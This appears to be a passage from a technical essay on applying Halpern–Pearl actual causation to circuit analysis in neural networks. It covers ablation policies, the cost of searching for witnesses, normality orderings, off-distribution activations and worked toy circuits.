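Corrupted-prompt values usually gave the best CMD, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because the evaluation used the same kind of value. These values had no advantage on the known circuit, where the test was whether the method had found the right edges. The differences there are small and come from a single model, but they fit the earlier result from the compiled model, where the algorithms succeeded once the standard used the same replacement as the search. The comparison also does not fully test optimal ablation, because Li and Janson learn the constants together with the circuit, while the benchmark computed them separately to save time.

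### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score does not identify a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network. Individual circuits also allowed more than one interpretation of what their neurons represented.

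If either of two name movers, A or B, is enough to produce "Mary", then {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all faithful circuits. These circuits are compatible as claims about sufficiency, but they conflict if each is claimed to be the mechanism the model used. Completeness rules out {A} and {B}. The modified definition of actual causation also favours {A, B} if both name movers were active on the clean prompt, but it favours {A} if B was an inactive backup.

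Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several tests. Necessity tests with clean freezing could be one of these. They examine what a particular component did on a particular prompt, and their results can differ between the components of two equally faithful circuits.

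### Is a score tied to one ablation enough?

One reply to the 2024 findings is that they reveal no inconsistency. "The circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference when these nodes take these means" is a precise statement about the network, and a different score with resampled edges measures something else. In causal terms, [E ← e, W ← w] φ is true or false for a given w. Miller and colleagues come close to this position when they ask researchers to describe their procedures exactly, and the benchmark applies it by fixing the corrupted prompts.

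The reply is correct, but a well-defined test can still be a poor one. Holding all the non-circuit components at their clean values is also well defined, and every circuit scores 100% on it. A researcher has to explain why a high score under a particular replacement supports their claim. For example, replacing the non-circuit components' values with their means over prompts with three unrelated names is suitable for testing how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in a sentence of this type, but it cannot show how the model comes to predict a name at all.

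The narrower reading causes the most trouble when researchers report a score for one replacement but describe the circuit as the one that performs the task. That description implies that the circuit would still work if the other components took many different values, which is closer to AC2(c). Testing a fixed circuit with several replacements would provide better evidence for this claim, especially if the values come from varied prompts and the researchers did not use them to find the circuit. Differences between the scores would also help locate what the circuit is missing. If the circuit works with means but fails with zeros, researchers can restore the means one component at a time to find which constant contribution it needs. In the invented network, this would identify G.

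## Choosing what to freeze: search, normality and off-distribution states

Experimenters usually test one frozen set, although under the Halpern–Pearl definitions any permitted set that reveals an effect can serve as a witness. Searching more sets takes a lot of computation, and experimenters must also decide which witnesses to accept, since some describe states that the network would never reach on its own.

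### The cost of a full search

If n components can be frozen, there are 2^n sets to try. If the experimenter also doesn't know which components form the cause, each one can be part of the candidate cause, frozen, or left free, which gives about 3^n combinations.

Halpern gives a reason to doubt that any shortcut around trying every set works in all cases. Deciding whether even a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them, and nobody has found one.

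Satisfiability is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula with variables X₁ to Xₙ can be made true by setting each variable to 0 or 1. Halpern turns this into a question about causes by adding a variable X₀, letting every other Xᵢ copy it, and setting Y = X₀ ∧ formula. In the actual context, all these variables are 0. Changing X₀ to 1 switches every Xᵢ to 1 except those frozen at 0, so choosing which variables to freeze is the same as choosing values for the formula. X₀ = 0 is therefore a cause of Y = 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, and a method that always found witnesses quickly would also solve satisfiability quickly.

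The other versions of the problem are harder, because they require more than one successful set.

| Definition | Complexity | What one has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Modified, single variable | NP-complete | Some frozen set reveals the dependence |
| Modified, any number of variables | D₁ᴾ-complete | Some frozen set works, and no smaller group is a cause |
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Some contingency works and passes every check in AC2(b) |
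| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete | Some contingency passes every check in AC2(b-u), and no smaller group is a cause |

Even checking a proposed solution to a problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ can require ruling out exponentially many exceptions. Problems in the classes beginning with D require showing both that one thing exists and that another does not. The original definition needs no separate minimality test because its causes are always single variables.

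These results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier. But there is no simple way to shorten the list of components to freeze. A component that stays unchanged when nothing is frozen can't safely be left off, because it may have received two influences that cancelled and could respond once another component is frozen.

### Exact search over input features

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, from August 2026, is the most direct attempt to compute Halpern–Pearl causes for neural networks. Its variables are a network's inputs, each true or false, and a separate causal model describes how the inputs affect each other. The network is a fixed function that turns the inputs into a prediction.

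In the paper's example, a network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as high risk. One applicant has high expenses and negative cashflow, and scores 0.66. Without high expenses, the score would be 0.41, so high expenses are a but-for cause. Removing the negative cashflow alone does not bring the score below 0.5, because in this applicant's context the causal model then switches on another feature, unsecured exposure. If that feature is frozen at its actual value of 0, removing the negative cashflow makes the applicant low risk. Negative cashflow is therefore also a cause, but a test that freezes nothing would miss it.

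The algorithm can rule out many frozen sets at once. For each candidate cause, it starts with every other feature undecided and computes lower and upper bounds on the network's output over all the ways of settling them. If the prediction stays the same everywhere in that range, the algorithm discards all those frozen sets. If the prediction changes everywhere in that range, it has found a witness. Otherwise, it picks an undecided feature and repeats the calculation twice, once with that feature frozen and once with it following its equation. The method is exact, so it returns every minimal cause, each with a witness that freezes as few features as possible.

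With a limit of 180 seconds per problem, the algorithm finished every test on models with up to 28 features, which have about 3^28, or 2.3 × 10^13, combinations. Brute force handled up to 20 features. At 34 features, the algorithm ran out of time on every problem. In a case study, the network flagged American households receiving food assistance so that their benefits could be checked for errors. The algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds to find the causes of each flag. The median number of causes was 23, so even an exact search may not give a short explanation. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median to 50, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious according to the paper's causal model.

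A search over internal components would be much larger. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs at each token position, which gives 3^156, or about 10^74, combinations at one position alone. Each component also produces a vector, which has infinitely many alternative values, while a true-or-false feature has only one. The paper acknowledges that for continuous variables one must first specify which interventions to allow.

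### Restricted searches

*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) made the search manageable by grouping pixels. It treated a pixel as a cause of the label if some set of other pixels could be painted over without changing the label, but painting over that pixel as well changed it. It assumed that pixels don't affect each other. Since an image has too many pixels to test every set, the method divided the image into four regions, tested combinations of regions, and subdivided only those that mattered.

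This method assumes that important pixels lie in important regions. Chockler and colleagues found that this held in their experiments but recognized that it could fail. One could search a transformer similarly, starting with whole layers and then splitting them into heads. The assumption is less safe there, because a layer can contain both a backup that needs freezing and a head that must stay free.

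As of May 2026, the Mechanistic Validity project offered no comparable tool for circuits. Its catalogue of tests for interpretability claims includes an entry titled *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, but the script for the test was only a placeholder. The entry makes a good case for such a test by pointing out that a head with an average patching score of 0.5 might contribute moderately on every prompt, or be decisive on half of them and irrelevant on the rest.

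The entry proposes a greedy search that ablates all the other components, then gradually restores them until the output depends on the tested one. This would be much faster than trying every set, but ablated values are usually not actual values, so finding dependence this way would not satisfy the modified definition. The entry's summary of AC2 also omits AC2(b), the second half of that condition in the older definitions. Without AC2(b), Billy's throw would count as a cause of the broken bottle. An implementation would need to either restrict the search to clean values or add the missing checks.

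### Normality orderings

Halpern introduced his ranking of contingencies by normality in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). Halpern and Hitchcock illustrated it with a hospital example in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011).

A hospital has 100 doctors. Doctor 1 forgets to treat the patient assigned to him, so the patient stays ill. Treatment by any of the 100 would have cured the patient, so every doctor's failure to treat him is a but-for cause. Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible worlds, with higher ranks for less normal ones. A world where the assigned doctor treats the patient has rank 1, the actual world has rank 2, and a world where an unassigned doctor treats him has rank 3. A witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one, so only doctor 1's omission is a cause.

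In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock replaced the numerical ranks with an ordering that leaves some worlds incomparable. A world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, and these values need not satisfy the equations. Writing s ⪰ s′ for "s is at least as normal as s′", the added condition in AC2(a) is

s(X ← x′, W ← w) ⪰ s(actual).

Incomparable worlds fail this condition, which matters in the example where an assassin decides against poisoning the coffee and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The actual world contains only antidote, and the witness world contains only poison. The ranking version gives both worlds rank 1, so taken literally it allows the witness, although Halpern and Hitchcock intended to exclude it. In the later version, the actual world is more typical because it has no poison, and the witness world is more typical because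 it has no antidote. Unless there is some further reason to rank them, the two are incomparable, and the antidote is not a cause of survival.

The rule adds a condition that witnesses must meet, so it can remove causes but not add them. In the hospital example, it removes even a but-for cause.

### The objection that normality is subjective

Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller could use the normality ordering to deny any causal claim by making the actual world more normal than every possible witness. "Normal" can also mean frequent, morally acceptable, permitted by a policy, or working as it should, as with a heart or spark plug. These standards can conflict, and not everyone agrees on them.

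They answer that the equations stay objective. Once someone has chosen the variables, experiments can settle what happens under each intervention, and the ordering does not change those results. In a companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they accept that the ordering makes actual causation partly subjective and do not see this as a problem. They think that judgments of actual causation mainly serve to assign responsibility after the event, and that people can give reasons for and against a choice of norms, as lawyers do in court.

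This answer is more convincing for hospitals than for attention heads. A hospital's rota and assigned duties explain why doctor 1 differs from doctor 2, but it is unclear what would make one internal state of a network more proper than another. Because a network's equations are known exactly, a researcher who wants an objective result could keep them and drop the normality ordering. The researcher would then have to accept witnesses such as the one that makes an antidote a cause of survival.

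### Could "normal" mean "close to the usual activations"?

Frequency is the easiest to measure in a network of the standards of normality that Halpern and Hitchcock list. A researcher could record activations on many ordinary prompts and accept a witness only if its activations resemble the recorded ones.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), has a tool that works roughly like this, although not as a test of actual causation. For each component, it estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations in clean runs. It then measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

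D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

By default, the library flags activations with D above 2. That limit is reasonable for a single number, but D grows with the number of coordinates in the vector. For normally distributed activations with 64 coordinates, D is typically about √64 = 8, so the limit would flag almost every clean activation as well.

The library labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores, and "harmless" if the effect is smaller. These labels are also a weak guide to causation, because patching a real cause should have a large effect.

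A more basic difficulty is that the tool scores components separately. In a noising experiment with clean freezing, every patched or frozen value comes from a real run, so each is ordinary unless one of the prompts was odd. A test of single components can therefore flag only those that were free to change, and the frozen values give no reason to prefer one frozen set to another.

At the other extreme, one could require that some input produce the whole state. This rule is too strict, for the same reason that Halpern's stability condition would rule out every useful freeze of an edge variable: a freeze makes a difference only if it violates the frozen component's equation, which never happens in an ordinary run. Even the freeze that makes Suzy's throw a cause would be excluded. (A change to the tested component violates an equation too, so the rule would need an exception for it.)

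A usable standard has to fall between these two and measure how unusual a combination of activations is.

### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

Such combinations arise easily. Suppose an early head E is active on half of all prompts and a backup B is active on the other half. E = 0 and B = 0 each occur on half the prompts, but never together. An experimenter creates this pair by ablating E on a prompt where it is active and holding B at its clean value of 0.

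Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching coordinates can also produce activations outside the natural set, unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every combination of coordinates is possible. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

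Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks, using three methods: adding the mean difference between two groups of activations, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction that carries some information and swaps the value along it between prompts. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from each other.

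They do not conclude that the methods are invalid. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, then adding a vector v with Wv = 0 cannot affect the answer, since W(h + v) = Wh, however far v takes the activation from its usual range. An unusual activation is harmful when it activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, because a patch could then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Which cases are harmful also depends on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the answer can still mislead someone studying an intermediate step.

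### Whether distance reveals the wrong mechanism

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural activations can identify these harmful cases. In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions succeed through an unused route, so the researchers built such routes into four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The added routes were inactive on every test prompt and left the models' normal decisions unchanged. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". They counted an intervention as succeeding through the wrong mechanism if it produced the intended answer with the added routes on but not with them off.

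Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two common measures of distance at the site of the intervention scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, which means the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task.

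Testing later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen reran each successful intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range from natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. It is similar to testing under a contingency, except that each neuron is kept within a range instead of fixed at a single value.

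Liu and Chen also built routes that spread a signal over 128 neurons. Each neuron stayed within its usual range, but the combination of values was unusual. For these routes, the range test scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version of the test that first moved each layer's activations towards combinations seen in natural runs scored 0.73 to 0.85 on several model–task pairs, but only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary values in an unusual combination can therefore produce a misleading success that current tests may miss.

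The researchers added these routes themselves, so the results do not show how common such routes are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the agreement task when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction that actually carried the information. These interventions are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, and the low rates in the other models do not cover routes that keep each neuron in its usual range. The experiments show what unusual activations can do, but they let later components recompute after the intervention, so they don't directly measure what happens when an experimenter holds those components at clean values.

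*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a case where departure from the usual activations does not explain an intervention's effect. The paper uses steering, patching and noise to test how Gemma 3 arrives at the confidence it states in words. Each intervention shifted the activations by about the same amount at two neighbouring token positions, but its effect on the stated confidence differed greatly between them. General disruption would probably have had similar effects at both. The paper also reports that the shifts stayed within natural variation. Its figures support this for the length of the activations but leave some doubt about their direction, because cosine similarity to clean activations exceeded 0.99 while the middle 90% of natural comparisons lay between 0.997 and 1.000. An equal shift at both positions also does not rule out a hidden route that starts at only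 one of them.

### Why a likely state can still fail

Even a perfect measure of how common a state is would not reproduce Halpern and Hitchcock's test, because their rule compares how normal the witness is with how normal the actual world is. In an invented example, 60% of a model's prompts have a singular subject and 40% have a plural one. A component N records which, and changing N puts the rest of the network in the state it normally has for the other kind of prompt. Both states are common. But if more frequent means more normal, N cannot be a cause of "is" on a singular prompt, because the witness is less normal than the actual world. N would still be a cause of "are" on a plural prompt, although nothing about how the model works justifies treating the two answers differently.

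A researcher could avoid this result by setting a fixed limit, such as accepting any state at or below the 99th percentile of unusualness among natural states, regardless of the clean run. This rule may be sensible for networks, but it differs from the one in *Graded Causation and Defaults*.

Frequency also cannot settle the main case that normality was meant to address. The backup and suppressor circuits described earlier behave identically, apart from a constant moved from one component to another. If the same prompts drive both circuits, each state is as frequent in one as in the other, and the distances between states are also the same. A measure based only on these quantities must therefore accept both witnesses or reject both. But freezing the backup gives a sensible verdict, while freezing the suppressor credits the name mover for overcoming suppression that it triggered itself.

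A standard of proper functioning could distinguish them, but someone would have to argue that one component's job is to stand in for the name mover and the other's is to oppose it, and that argument could not be made from activation statistics.

Researchers can use normality to describe witnesses rather than to accept or reject them. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* grades a cause by its most normal witness. An experimenter could likewise report each successful frozen set and how unusual the resulting activations were, so that readers can apply their own cutoff.

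### Three policies on one circuit

An invented circuit shows how the choice of policy affects the result. An early head A is 1 in the clean run. Two name movers, P and Q, copy A, and a backup B switches on only when A is off. The model answers "Mary" if any of the last three is active:

P = A; Q = A; B = ¬A; D = P ∨ Q ∨ B.

In the clean run, A = P = Q = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. The experimenter changes A to 0 and can freeze any of P, Q and B at its clean value.

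| Frozen | P | Q | B | D | Could an input produce this state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes, if A is 0 on some prompt |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| P and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Q and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Freezing nothing misses A because the backup takes over. Testing the path through P by freezing everything off it, Q and B, also fails because Q keeps the output unchanged. The test of the path through Q fails for the same reason, and if all three components are frozen, A cannot affect the output. Only freezing B alone works. A = 1 is therefore an actual cause under the modified definition, with witness ({B}, 0, 0), although both of the usual policies miss it. No input could produce the state used in the successful test, and the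 only state that an input could produce comes from a test that misses the cause.

A researcher who declares in advance that they will try every set of at most one component needs four runs, finds the witness, and reports that one of the four sets succeeded. A different choice of units can make the search fail. If P and B belong to the same layer and the researcher freezes only whole layers, there are again four sets to try (nothing, the layer with P and B, the layer with Q, and both layers), and all four fail.

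After a successful search, the researcher still has to check what B contributed in the clean run before concluding that A caused the answer. The table would be the same if B were a suppressor, with B = 0 meaning that it pushes towards "John".

Allowing many different sets of components to be frozen creates another difficulty. In a second invented circuit, "Mary" leads by 1, and one component directly contributes 0.2 of that lead. When the experimenter removes this component, ten later components each raise the lead by 0.1 and ten others each lower it by 0.1. If nothing is frozen, these responses cancel and the lead falls to 0.8. The lead also falls to 0.8 if all twenty are frozen, so the component does not count as decisive under either policy.

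A full search of the twenty components gives a different result. If the experimenter freezes the ten that would have helped and leaves the other ten free, the lead falls to −0.2 and "Mary" loses. Of the 1,048,576 possible sets, freezing any of 211 removes the lead, and each of those contains at least eight components. The component counts as an actual cause, but only because the search selected the later responses that hurt the answer most. Reporting only one of the 211 sets would make the component look far more important than reporting the whole search would.

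Chockler and colleagues' measure of responsibility expresses the difference simply. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the smallest contingency that reveals a cause. If k counts frozen components, A has a responsibility of 1/2 in the first circuit, and the component in the second circuit has a responsibility of 1/9. A but-for cause would score 1. In a real network, a limited search can give only a lower bound on this score, because a smaller successful set may lie outside the family that the researcher declared.
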